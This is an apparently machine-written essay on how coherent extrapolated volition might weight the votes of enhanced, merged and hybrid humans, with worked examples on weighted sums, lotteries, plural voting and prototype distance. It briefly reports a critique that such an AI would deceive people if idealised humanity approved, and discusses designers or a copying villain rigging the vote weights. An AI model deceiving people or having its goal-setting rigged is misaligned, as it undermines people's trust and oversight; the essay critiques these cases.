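# Fractional votes for partly human beings in humanity's extrapolated volition

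## Extrapolated volition and the question of who counts for how much

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders can give it any goal they like. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want under those conditions. The AI would act where people's extrapolated volitions agree and mostly leave things alone where they do not.

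The proposal assumes that everyone can tell who is human, which may stop being true. People may edit their children's genes to improve memory, link their brains together, or hand over part of their thinking to machines. Somebody would then have to decide whether each of the resulting beings counts fully in humanity's volition, as a fraction, or not at all. Writers on CEV have occasionally mentioned such fractions, but nobody seems to have published a complete scheme for them.

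### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A, but the diamond is in B. Somebody who knows this and hands him A has respected his decision, but it would be strange to call that helping him, since he asked for A only because he thought it held the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

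That case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs from the real Fred by a single fact. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like. Fred would need years of schooling before he could have a view, and his view might depend on how those years went. Still, some of his present wishes bear on the question. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even if he does not know what a paperclip is.

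The extrapolation also takes into account how a person hopes to grow. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve because he hates him, but gives a high-minded reason for it. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he had grown in the way he hopes to. The AI would work on a model of Fred's mind and leave his brain unchanged. For instance, it could add knowledge to the model and estimate what Fred would think after fifty more years of growing up.

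The further the model moves from the real person, the less one can trust the result. Yudkowsky calls this gap *distance* and measures it by how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. *Spread* is the extent to which an extrapolation could come out several ways, depending on chance or on things nobody can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't get one. A wish with a lot of distance, spread or muddle counts for less when the AI compares it with other people's wishes.

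### How CEV combines people

Agreement counts for more when more people share it, when they feel strongly, and when their views are settled. CEV is therefore not majority voting. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might offset a minor, muddled one among 60%.

He also wants it to take little consensus to rule out a narrow part of the possible futures, but a lot to guide humanity into one narrow future. His example is a prediction, 80% likely to be right, that our very distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. This is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

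Yudkowsky does not say how much agreement is enough. He imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, and he thinks this might be enough for writing the next procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky and others edited and last updated in 2023, describes what the AI should do when agreement is lacking. If people coherently want not to be killed by a paperclip-making machine but differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the deaths and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

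Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they described a pleasant world to live in but did not necessarily belong in the "initial dynamic", his term for the starting procedure, which the designers choose and which can be rewritten by its own vote. He worried that a procedure built on compromise could never get rid of compromise, and thought that a strong enough win might have to be able to replace the procedure outright. He left both versions in the text. CEV therefore has considerations about how to combine people's volitions, but no formula.

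Recent writers tend to treat CEV as an earlier proposal they have moved away from. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that a shared human core underlies our various moralities. If that is right, CEV would have much less agreement to find. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that the only test of a right answer is what idealised humanity would want, so the AI would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception. None of these is an objection to any particular way of counting people, but the last makes the counting more important, because if nothing outside the volitions limits the outcome, the outcome depends heavily on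 whose volitions are included.

### Having a vote and being cared about

The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. In the version Arbital describes, it contains every human now alive, with equal weight, including small children, uncontacted tribes, and any frozen patients who could be revived. It leaves out other mammals, the dead, and intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. This is chiefly because living humans are a simple group to agree on and can always vote to include others.

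A being outside the base may still do well. Most people would presumably gain very little from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small minority that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it. But each voter has a limited "share of Earth's destiny-determination", as the Arbital page puts it, and a vegan who uses part of that share to protect cows has less left for anything else. The cow has no share, so it matters only as far as some voter cares about it.

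Beings left out of the extrapolation base would count only as far as those included cared about them. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) asks the reader to imagine a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI. After long reflection, the men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but hardly anyone would accept the arrangement on that possibility alone. Moret thinks the same reasoning applies to animals and digital minds, and would include in the base every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

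Commenters on *Moral Alignment*, a LessWrong post, had much the same argument. One objected that under CEV only humans are a source of values, with posthumans and AIs included only as far as humans care about them. The same commenter asked what would be right in a society that was only a quarter human. Another replied that a place in the extrapolation base goes to those whose cooperation is needed to build the AI, regardless of moral status, and that nobody needs to coordinate with animals.

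That reply works much better for cows than for people with machine parts in their heads, who can vote in ordinary elections, fund laboratories and refuse to cooperate. If cooperation is the reason for giving someone a vote, many partly human beings already qualify.

The distinction also means that a fractional weight would apply to a person's influence over the AI. If a man has a weight of 0.4, his wishes have 40% of the usual force in deciding what the AI does. This does not make his pain matter 40% as much as other people's, and his welfare may still matter completely to everyone who votes. He risks losing influence over questions on which he and the other voters disagree, or which they have not thought about.

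### Three kinds of partly human being

One commenter on *Moral Alignment* asked what a human-centred AI would do once "humanity" had split into several subspecies. No such split has happened yet, so the following cases are invented.

An *enhanced* person might be a woman whose parents had her genes edited and who remembers nearly everything she reads, but whose brain is entirely biological. A *merged* being is one mind that used to be several, such as two sisters who have linked their brains for so long that they share their memories and make every decision together. A *hybrid* does part of their thinking in a machine, like a man who lost much of his brain to a stroke and now reasons with the help of an implanted computer. An *unmodified human* has no enhancement and does none of their thinking in a machine.

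It is unclear how many voters the sisters are, and one may wonder how much of the man's reasoning is his own.

The enhanced woman looks like the easiest case, and discounting her vote at all seems odd. Extrapolation gives every model more knowledge and faster thought, and Yudkowsky expressly lets it add computing power and neurons, so she would lose part of her vote for actually having what the procedure imagines for everybody. This objection is not decisive, because an edit that changed what she cares about, as well as how much she remembers, would start her extrapolation from different values, which neither she nor anyone else might have chosen on reflection.

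### A weight for each being

The simplest way to write down a scheme of fractions is as a weighted sum:

W(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x)

Here x is a possible outcome, and i runs over the beings in the extrapolation base. uᵢ(x) is how strongly being i, after extrapolation, prefers x. Everyone's preferences have to be measured on the same scale, which is a large assumption when the minds are very unlike. The weight wᵢ multiplies being i's preferences, with 1 for a whole vote and 0 for none. The AI works out W for each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest W.

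Suppose a population of 210 consists of 100 unmodified humans, who want outcome A, and 60 enhanced people and 50 hybrids, who want B. Everyone cares equally strongly, so each person's u is 1 for the outcome they want and 0 for the other.

| Weights for unmodified, enhanced, hybrid | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 0 | A |
| 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 60 + 50 = 110 | B |
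| 1, 0.8, 0.4 | 100 | 48 + 20 = 68 | A |

Everyone's wishes are the same in every row, so the designers settle the outcome when they choose the weights. If enhanced people and hybrids share a single weight, B wins only if that weight is above 100/110, or about 0.91. A discount of one tenth, which might seem a modest concession to people's doubts, gives the result to A. If enhanced people keep whole votes and only hybrids are discounted, B wins as long as a hybrid counts for more than 0.8 of a vote.

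The sum is cruder than CEV. It could allow for muddle by shrinking a confused person's u, but it has no counterpart to Yudkowsky's rule that steering needs more agreement than blocking. Adding one would require something like a minimum margin of victory. By his standards, neither side has much of a case. With whole votes, 52% of the population supports B, compared with about 80% in his own illustration, and the other 48% object just as strongly. A CEV that followed his rules would probably leave the choice between A and B alone. The example must therefore also assume that the AI cannot do this, because doing nothing would amount to choosing one of the two.

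### What else a fraction could mean

"Four tenths" can mean a multiplier on preferences, but it has at least three other readings, which can give different results with the same weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.4.

The fraction could be a fraction of a vote in the ordinary sense, with each hybrid casting four tenths of a ballot however much they care. If everyone cares equally, the totals are the same as before, and A wins by 100 to 68. But suppose B matters three times as much to the hybrids as A or B does to anybody else. The hybrids' contribution to the weighted sum then rises from 20 to 60, and B wins by 108 to 100, while their contribution to the ballot count stays at 20 and B still loses.

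A fraction could also be a share of something divisible, such as land, energy or computing time. The weights add up to 168, so the unmodified humans would get 100/168 of the total, or about 60%, the enhanced about 29% and the hybrids about 12%. Each group could pursue its own plan with its share, so nobody would lose outright. This is attractive where it works, but it cannot settle a question that needs one answer for everybody, such as what the next voting rule should be. Influence might also be divisible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a "parliamentary model" for weighing rival ethical theories, in which each theory has a limited amount of influence, much of which can go toward the decisions that matter most under that theory. The vegans' share of influence works in the same way. A hybrid with four tenths of the usual influence could still prevail on the one matter he cared about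 most by giving up nearly all influence over other matters.

Finally, a fractional vote could be a smaller chance of deciding the outcome. The AI would hold a lottery in which a hybrid has four tenths of a ticket, and A would win with a probability of about 60% and B with about 40%. Arbital recommends something like this for small things, such as flipping a coin when two people want different juices and no juice suits both.

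Bargaining from a lottery may be dangerous when the stakes are large. Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg in a note he added to the page in 2023. Suppose that people bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose also that 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would do better to surrender the whole future in exchange for a promise of no hell, and the 1% can hold out for that deal. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery. In a weighted sum of preferences, the 1% would not have this leverage, because the hell would count as −100 for each of the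 other 99%.

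## One whole vote each, with later changes left to the voters

The simplest weight for a partly human being is 1. The designers would pick an easily recognised group, give everyone in it a whole vote in the first round, and let those voters change the weights afterwards. People can favour this without believing that a hybrid is exactly as human as anyone else, because most of the arguments for it concern what the designers are entitled to decide and what other people will tolerate.

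Whoever builds a superintelligent AI could give himself a million votes. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who start with no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it is fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky will take anybody's advice on whether to listen to Dennis, but he deletes the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. An adviser who cannot ask for the world for himself has little reason to recommend giving it to Dennis, and is more likely to recommend a rule that treats people alike.

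In a harder version, members of al-Qaeda are writing the AI. They are careful by their own standards and afraid of making a mistake they cannot see. They would like to tell an American atheist in the same position to follow the Qur'an, but he would ignore them, just as they would ignore him if he told them to give up Islam. Yudkowsky thinks the advice both sides could accept is to extrapolate the volition of everyone in the world.

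An unmodified designer can try the same test on the weights 1, 0.8 and 0.4. A hybrid designer equally attached to his own kind might choose 0.4 for unmodified humans, 0.8 for the enhanced and 1 for hybrids. Outcome B would then win by 98 to 40, instead of losing by 100 to 68. If the unmodified designer objects, he needs a reason for his own weights that a hybrid could also accept. Both might accept, for example, that an implant that only repeats its manufacturer's instructions should not earn anyone a vote.

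Equal votes do not make the designers neutral. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* proposes that anyone tempted to shape the world to their own taste should pass the choice to the right decision process. But somebody has to choose that process, and Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision.

### A line people can agree on

Equal votes might also give people less to fight about, which is one of Yudkowsky's aims for the starting procedure. In Arbital's example, Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree. Alice wants the AI to follow hers, but she needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. They have no reason to support her unless her volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs, and even then they may as well ask for everyone's volition to count. Agreement is also easier before anyone has seen the result, as two honest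 physicists who disagree about the electron's mass can still agree on how to measure it.

"Everyone" is a *focal point*, or Schelling point (after the economist Thomas Schelling), an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. Two friends who lose each other in a strange town might both go to the railway station, even if neither likes it there. Among the possible weights for a hybrid's vote, only 0 and 1 clearly stand out in this way. If somebody proposes 0.4, somebody else can propose 0.35 or 0.5, and every group will have its favourite.

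In the 2025 discussion under *Moral Alignment*, the LessWrong user Habryka defended equal votes on similar grounds. He thought any reasonable allocation of weight was so much better than fighting over world domination that he would not quibble over the details. He also expected people to audit the AI's instructions, which favours simple ones, and thought complicated schemes make agreement harder. Another commenter imagined vegans demanding votes for animals, ancestor worshippers demanding votes for the dead, and other groups making similar demands. If each group refused to join until the rest gave in, the powerful would do as they liked.

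This argument depends on a definition of "human" that is obvious to everyone. "All living humans" is clear enough today, but once there are hybrids who do half their thinking in a machine, people will disagree about whether the phrase includes them, and both sides will think the answer is obvious.

Arbital gives three reasons for including small children and uncontacted tribes: they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if the designers left them out, and ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead. All three reasons also apply to a man with an implant, whose wife would certainly take offence if he were left out. A designer who wanted to restore a sharp line could give a whole vote to everyone born to human parents, or to everyone above some minimum of mental capacity. Under the birth rule, the two sisters who have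 merged would presumably keep two votes. It is unclear how that rule would apply to a mind that somebody copies into a machine, and even less clear how it would apply to a million copies.

### Rival lines and unequal bargainers

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that equality among living people is much of a focal point. One person might want equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. A rich woman might want weight to follow people's present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might include future generations. The commenter thought that each of them could make a case, and that their proposals were a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives.

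The same commenter's second objection is harder to answer. If the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement. Equal votes would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved a reason to break it. If a laboratory of 1,000 people controlled the AI, its members would together hold one eight-millionth of the vote among eight billion equal voters. The commenter compared the problem to that of a new dictator of the world who wants to be decent and could either divide all resources equally or leave them where they are. People would have fair complaints about both.

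Many people care about what happens in the world at large, and their wishes would conflict even if a superintelligent AI made everyone rich. The commenter accepted that such wealth would leave people who only want happy, normal lives with little to fight over. The choice between A and B is a dispute about the world at large, since both groups could be comfortable under either outcome and still want different futures. The only person who replied directly on the page pointed the commenter to some newly added sections and predicted that they would not be satisfying.

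One of Habryka's opponents knew of no bargain that had ended in giving everyone in the world equal weight, and expected a few powerful people to agree on an ad hoc division instead. Habryka answered that direct democracies exist, and that "one person one vote" is surprisingly close to how people already govern themselves. He also doubted that the powerful could make an openly unequal deal without setting off a race that ruined the future for everyone. A third commenter thought that governments had shared power largely because they needed people's work, and that this need might not last.

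The sceptics may well be right about what would happen. Their objection weakens the claim that equal votes would keep the peace, but it does not make equal votes unfair. It also gives little support to weighting votes by degree of humanness, because bargaining by power would probably give each member of a rich enhanced family more than one vote, and a poor stroke patient with an implant less than one, for reasons unrelated to how human they are.

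### Letting the voters change the rule

The designers don't have to draw the line between voters and nonvoters exactly right if the voters can move it later. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people alive today and let them decide in a later round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Leaving room for such changes is one of his reasons for beginning with a collective decision instead of an AI that serves each individual separately. A collective can vote to let everyone go their own way, but if the designers permanently protected each individual's wishes, nobody could later change what counted as an individual or how individuals' wishes should interact.

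A commenter in the *Moral Alignment* discussion likewise thought the question of animals could wait until people were wiser, and another replied that it might be too late by then. Chimpanzees could not vote for their own admission and would depend on humans to propose it. But most hybrids will have been voting in ordinary elections all their lives, so excluding them would take away something they already had.

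Yudkowsky strongly disliked a different kind of unequal voting, in which people are weighted by wisdom and kindness, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He was answering somebody who asked whether a rare group with a better vision might be a better guide than everyone together. If the voters chose such a rule, a majority would still have to decide what counted as wise or kind, and programmers who wrote in their own criteria would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the best people were not good enough as they are, the AI would have to extrapolate them too, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone.

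Giving each hybrid 0.4 of a vote can disenfranchise them in effect, because a group can have votes and still have no *voting power*, meaning the ability to change a result. Suppose that everyone in the population of 210 cares equally strongly and each group votes together. With whole votes, the unmodified, enhanced and hybrid groups have 100, 60 and 50, and any two of them can outvote the third. With the graded weights they have 100, 48 and 20, so the unmodified humans win every time and the hybrids have no voting power. The enhanced people also lose all of theirs, even though their share of the total stays at two sevenths (60/210 and 48/168).

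Now suppose the first round decides whether later rounds use whole or graded votes, and each group votes for the rule that gives it more power. The unmodified humans want graded votes and the other two groups want whole ones. Whole votes win by 110 to 100 if the first round uses whole votes, but graded votes win by 100 to 68 if it uses graded ones. Either way, the voters keep the weights they started with. If enhanced people and hybrids each started with 0.95 of a vote, the result would be full equality, but at 0.9 it would not.

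Yudkowsky thought that different acceptable starting points might lead to different stable end states, each best by its own standard, and that this would be all right as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. This may be less reassuring to a hybrid whose starting point leaves it with 0.4 of a vote permanently.

Selfish voters could also go beyond these two rules. If everyone starts with a whole vote, the enhanced people and the hybrids could use their 110 votes to remove the 100 unmodified humans from the electorate. The 60 enhanced people could then remove the 50 hybrids and keep everything. But hybrids who foresaw this would refuse to join the first vote, and so would the smaller partner in any other alliance. Equality might therefore survive even among thoroughly selfish people, if they think ahead and no group has a majority of its own. If votes start out graded, the unmodified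 humans already have a majority and need no partner.

These results depend on the numbers. If 120 of the 210 people were unmodified, they could take everything under whole votes too, and the first partly human beings will probably be a far smaller minority than the remaining 90. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the weights would give some protection. Under the graded weights, removing anyone's vote would then take 112 of the 168 votes, and the unmodified humans have only 100. But the requirement would also make bad starting weights harder to correct.

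### Voters who are better than that

All this assumes that extrapolated people vote out of self-interest. But extrapolation takes account of how people hope to grow, and many hope to be fair. Starting from graded votes, equality would win by 85 to 83 if 17 of the 100 unmodified humans voted for it on principle. If a two-thirds majority were required, 44 of them would need to vote for it.

Fair-minded people might also decide that grading is right. If everyone started with a whole vote, grading would win by 106 to 104 if six enhanced people or hybrids were persuaded to support it. The charge of disenfranchisement would then be weaker, because some of the people losing part of their vote would have approved the rule after long reflection, although 104 people would still have voted against it.

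Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity, after extrapolation, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Even so, he refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote would be wrong. He would rather let the voters write one. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge", a person who reviews the outcome before the AI acts on it and can only approve or stop it.

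An off switch is much safer than adjustable vote weights. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try perhaps three different procedures if the first gave a terrible result, but he calls it gerrymandering to keep trying procedures until one gives the result they want. With adjustable weights, a designer who wanted A would need only two tries. He could run the procedure with whole votes, see B win, lower the vote of everyone except unmodified humans to 0.9, and get A by 100 to 99.

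Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard, for the case where 90% of people would happily allow the creation of artificial people as slaves. The AI first works out what everyone on Earth would want, counting everyone equally. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets them accept or reject the first result without amending it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors reject this second result too, the AI shuts down.

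This proposal treats people less equally than the one it protects. The contributors get a veto that nobody else has, and a man whose extrapolated self was partly considerate and partly ruthless might keep only part of his vote. But the AI would reduce his influence because of how he would treat other people, and it would apply the same rule to unmodified humans and hybrids. Anyone who complained would be asking others to show consideration for a part of him that would not show them any.

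### Mill's plural voting

Unequal votes have respectable defenders. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that every eligible citizen have a vote and that people with more education or more demanding occupations have several. Giving some people extra votes is equivalent to giving others a fraction of a vote. Weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.4 give the same results as five votes for each unmodified human, four for each enhanced person and two for each hybrid.

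Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, argues that Mill's system is close to the best one for reaching correct decisions. In his example, Jones is ill and must choose between two treatments, one of which will save his life. He asks four interns, each of whom has a 60% chance of being right, and a specialist with a 75% chance. If each doctor has one vote, Jones survives 73.4% of the time, so he would do slightly better to ignore the interns and follow the specialist. The best rule weights each doctor by

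w = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the doctor's chance of being right. This gives the specialist about 1.10 and each intern about 0.41, which means that an intern counts for a little over a third of the specialist. The specialist then gets her way unless all four interns are against her, and Jones survives 76.3% of the time.

The calculation works because the doctors all want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. Mulligan distinguishes this from combining competing preferences fairly, where there is no correct answer. The people who want A and the people who want B might agree about every fact and still want different futures. Extrapolation would also remove much of the reason for giving the specialist extra weight, since an extrapolated intern would know what the specialist knows.

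One could reply that extrapolated people share at least one goal, such as justice, and are trying to find out what it requires. Mulligan thinks agreement on even so thin a goal would be enough for his theory to apply. But then votes should be weighted by people's ability to work out what is just. The enhanced woman who remembers nearly everything she reads would have a claim to more than one vote, and there would be no obvious reason to cut hers to 0.8.

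Mill's limits on plural voting would also rule out the graded scheme. He did not want the people with extra votes to be able to outvote everyone else combined, and the unmodified humans, with 100 votes out of 168, can do that. Mulligan leaves aside whether unequal votes are just, and says he has no idea whether they would produce better results in practice.

### The three-fifths clause

The best-known fraction of a person in political history comes from the US Constitution of 1787, which gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of its enslaved population. Enslaved people could not vote, so their owners and other free voters chose who filled the extra seats.

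Suppose a state had 300,000 free people and 200,000 enslaved people. The three-fifths clause would have counted them as 420,000 people, giving each free resident 1.4 times as much representation as a resident of a state without slavery. Counting enslaved people fully would have raised this to about 1.67 times. Not counting them at all would have lowered it to 1, which would have been better for them.

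The argument over the three-fifths ratio was about money and seats, and had little to do with how human anyone was. Congress had proposed the same fraction in 1783 to divide expenses among the states. Southern delegates wanted to count fewer enslaved people then, because a larger count meant a larger bill, and Northern delegates wanted to count more. When the count was used to allocate seats in Congress in 1787, the two sides largely switched positions. By then three-fifths was a familiar number, which suggests that even an odd fraction can become a focal point once people have agreed on it.

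The clause is also a precedent for weights that give power to those who benefit from keeping them. It gave additional seats to the states with most to lose from abolishing slavery, and it lasted until the Civil War. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) replaced it with a full count, but this was of little use to most Black citizens in the South once their states stopped them from voting and kept the seats gained by counting them.

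The comparison with extrapolated volition fails here because a weight of 0.4 would multiply the hybrid's own wishes, so raising it to 1 would give him more influence over the AI. The comparison would hold if somebody else controlled what he wanted. For example, if the company that made his implant could adjust his opinions, and the AI extrapolated him from those, the company would get most of the benefit of a whole vote.

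## Weights by resemblance to unmodified humans or by share of biological thinking

A designer who worries about the company behind the implant might want to give the stroke patient less weight the more of his thinking the implant does. She could score every being's *degree of humanness* from 0 to 1 and use that score as its weight. The score might measure how closely a being resembles an unmodified human, or what share of its thinking happens in living tissue. The enhanced woman would score high on the second measure, since her brain is entirely biological, and lower on the first, since hardly anyone has a memory like hers.

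Fractional votes avoid a sharp cutoff. If a hybrid got a whole vote when a machine did 49% of his thinking and no vote when it did 51%, the designers would need a reason for drawing the line at half, and they probably wouldn't have one. Grading also fits how people treat partial membership elsewhere. Someone who wants to know what a village thinks of a new road might listen to summer residents, but not as much as to those who live there all year. An AI that follows humanity's volition could similarly give a mostly mechanical being some weight, but less than an unmodified human.

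Grading might also limit the influence of alien values. People could alter themselves in small steps, approving of each one, and end up wanting things that nobody alive today would think worth wanting. If their weight fell as they changed, more of the decision would stay with people who had not changed. But grading reduces only each individual's influence, so a large enough group of hybrids could still prevail, as 251 of them would against 100 unmodified humans if each hybrid had 0.4 of a vote.

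Nobody seems to have defended votes of this kind in print. The closest argument is in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, which is about moral value, not votes. The post points out that if happiness just means satisfying a reward function, a machine that wants only paperclips is happy whenever it makes one, and an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain" might be happy too. The writer doesn't care about the switch, and therefore values the experiences of other beings insofar as they are similar to human experience.

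The writer then suggests, with less confidence, that consciousness itself is similarity to one's own mind. On that view, an American would have to regard someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than another American, which the writer is very reluctant to accept. A commenter raises a different objection, that a species that had never had humour would see no value in it if someone invented it. The writer is not troubled by this, because on an anti-realist view of morality nobody could show that species to be objectively wrong. That answer may be enough for one person's ethics, but people designing a vote need a measure that the hybrids could also accept.

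### Distance from a prototype

To score resemblance, the designers need something for people to resemble. They could describe a *prototype*, a typical unmodified human, as a list of numbers, and work out the distance d between the prototype and each being. One standard way to turn a distance into a weight is

w = exp(−d²/s²)

The weight is 1 at the prototype and falls toward 0 as d grows, with s setting how fast it falls. It is about 0.37 at d = s and about 0.02 at d = 2s.

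Suppose the designers use two features, memory and the share of a being's thinking that happens in a machine. They measure memory in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people vary (about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average). The enhanced woman is 3 above the average and the stroke patient is 1 below it. Machine share is more awkward, because every unmodified human has a share of zero, so there is no variation to base a unit on. The designers have to make one up. The woman's machine share is zero and the man's is 50%. To get d², the designers square the difference on each feature and add the squares. With s = 5, the results are:

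| Unit for machine share | Woman's d² | Man's d² | Woman's weight | Man's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 3² + 0² = 9 | 1² + 5² = 26 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 25 percentage points | 3² + 0² = 9 | 1² + 2² = 5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Neither unit is silly, but the first makes the woman twice as human as the man and the second puts him ahead of her.

The choice of s can also decide the outcome, and the designers cannot work out which value to use from facts about anyone's brain. This example uses the same population of 210 and the first unit, and treats this woman and this man as typical of their groups. If every unmodified human has a whole vote, A wins by 100 to 93 when s is 10, and B wins by 102 to 100 when s is 15.

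Giving every unmodified human a whole vote departs from the formula. A woman born with an equally good memory is also 3 standard deviations from the average, so she should get 0.70 too, as should someone whose memory is equally far below average. Weights fall further as more features are counted. Someone who differs from the average by one standard deviation on each of 100 features is quite ordinary, but has a d² of 100 and, at s = 5, a weight of about 0.02. The designers can raise s as they add features, though unusual people will still get less than typical ones. Or they can exempt unmodified humans from the formula, but then two women with the same memory get 1 and 0.70 depending on how they came by it, which restores a sharp line between unmodified and modified people.

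The designers could drop the prototype and measure each being's distance from the nearest unmodified human. That would give a whole vote to every unmodified human, but also to any hybrid who closely resembled a single very odd person.

Choosing the features is harder than choosing the units. In the discussion under Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a commenter asked for a definition of "human", was told "featherless biped", and asked what this would mean for amputees. A more serious problem is whether the list of features should include what a being wants. Another commenter, MugaSofer, noted that for every possible human mind there is another with its wishes reversed. If the list leaves out wishes, the reversed mind may be at distance zero and get a whole vote, so the scheme does nothing to keep out alien values. If the list includes wishes, people lose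 part of their vote for wanting unusual things, and there is less point in asking what they want.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) offers a possible way to choose. It proposes replacing CEV with a scientific definition of human values, drawn from evolutionary psychology, that explains why people value what they do. A designer could borrow the idea and score beings on whether they have the drives that evolution gave people, such as attachment to their children. The stroke patient would probably get a full score, and so would the enhanced woman unless the edit had changed her drives. This seems a better list than memory and machine parts. It still discounts some people for what they want, because it is a list of wants, but people with the same drives can disagree about almost everything, including A and B.

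### Who chooses the prototype

Wei Dai objected to prototypes more generally. His post imagines a villain who captures CEV by making a trillion copies of himself. One commenter suggested that the AI could avoid this by extrapolating every possible human instead of only existing ones. Wei Dai replied that the AI would need a definition that picked out human minds from all possible minds. The definition could describe a prototype and count every mind within a certain distance of it as human, but then the result would depend entirely on the prototype. Designers who could choose the prototype freely could get any outcome they wanted, and they might as well tell the AI to extrapolate their own volition.

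He was discussing an electorate of possible minds. If the prototype only sets the weights of existing beings, a dishonest designer has less room to manipulate the vote. He cannot invent voters who agree with him, but he can still give those who disagree almost no weight. Suppose he makes himself the prototype and the other eight billion people are all at a distance of 3. At s = 5, they have 0.70 of a vote each and easily outvote him. At s = 0.5, they have exp(−36) each, and all eight billion together have about two millionths of a vote against his one.

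People would probably notice that, but they would find it harder to object to a designer who tried several respectable schemes and kept the one he liked. Two reasonable options each for the prototype, the features, the units and s make sixteen schemes. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try about three starting procedures, which he calculates would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. He says they should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen, which would give them 4 bits.

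Wei Dai pointed out that if the prototype is the average of everyone alive, copies can shift it. If 100 people are at 0 on some feature and one man is at 10, the average is close to 0, so at s = 5 the 100 have whole votes and he has 0.02 of a vote. If he makes 299 copies of himself, the average moves to 7.5, his own weight rises to 0.78, and the weight of each of the 100 falls to 0.11. This works even if the copies can't vote, as long as they count toward the average. A median would stay at 0 until the man and his copies made up half the population.

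The designers could also fix the prototype at a date before anyone had a reason to tamper with it. A commenter on the post considered fixing the whole electorate this way, using the population of the year 2000. That raises the question of why the groups that multiplied fastest between 1900 and 2000 should keep their gains, and using the population of 1900 raises the same question about earlier growth. Somebody replied that the villain, unlike those groups, multiplies in order to win. Somebody else answered that groups have also been shrunk on purpose, through massacre, and that nobody proposes to add a couple of million Carthaginians to the vote because Rome destroyed Carthage. Fixing only the prototype is less drastic, since people born later could still vote, but their votes might count for less over the centuries just because ordinary people had changed.

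Another commenter proposed nearly the opposite of weighting by resemblance, with a mind counting for more the further it is from the minds already counted. All the villain's copies would then have little more than one vote between them. Somebody compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a handful of cranks would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. Replying to a different proposal for dealing with copies, a commenter warned that measures of difference would make insane people count heavily, while the basic precepts of Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person. It seems strange for a person's influence to depend on how many other people are like him, whether being unusual lowers his weight or raises it.

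### How much of a person's thinking is biological

Measuring the biological share of someone's thinking does not require a prototype, but it is difficult to decide what to count.

The designers could weight each vote by how much of the person's brain tissue is biological. The cerebellum has about a tenth of the brain's mass and about four fifths of its neurons. If a chip replaced a patient's cerebellum, her brain would be about 90% biological by mass but about 20% by number of neurons. She would presumably want much the same things as before, since much of the cerebellum's work is coordinating movement.

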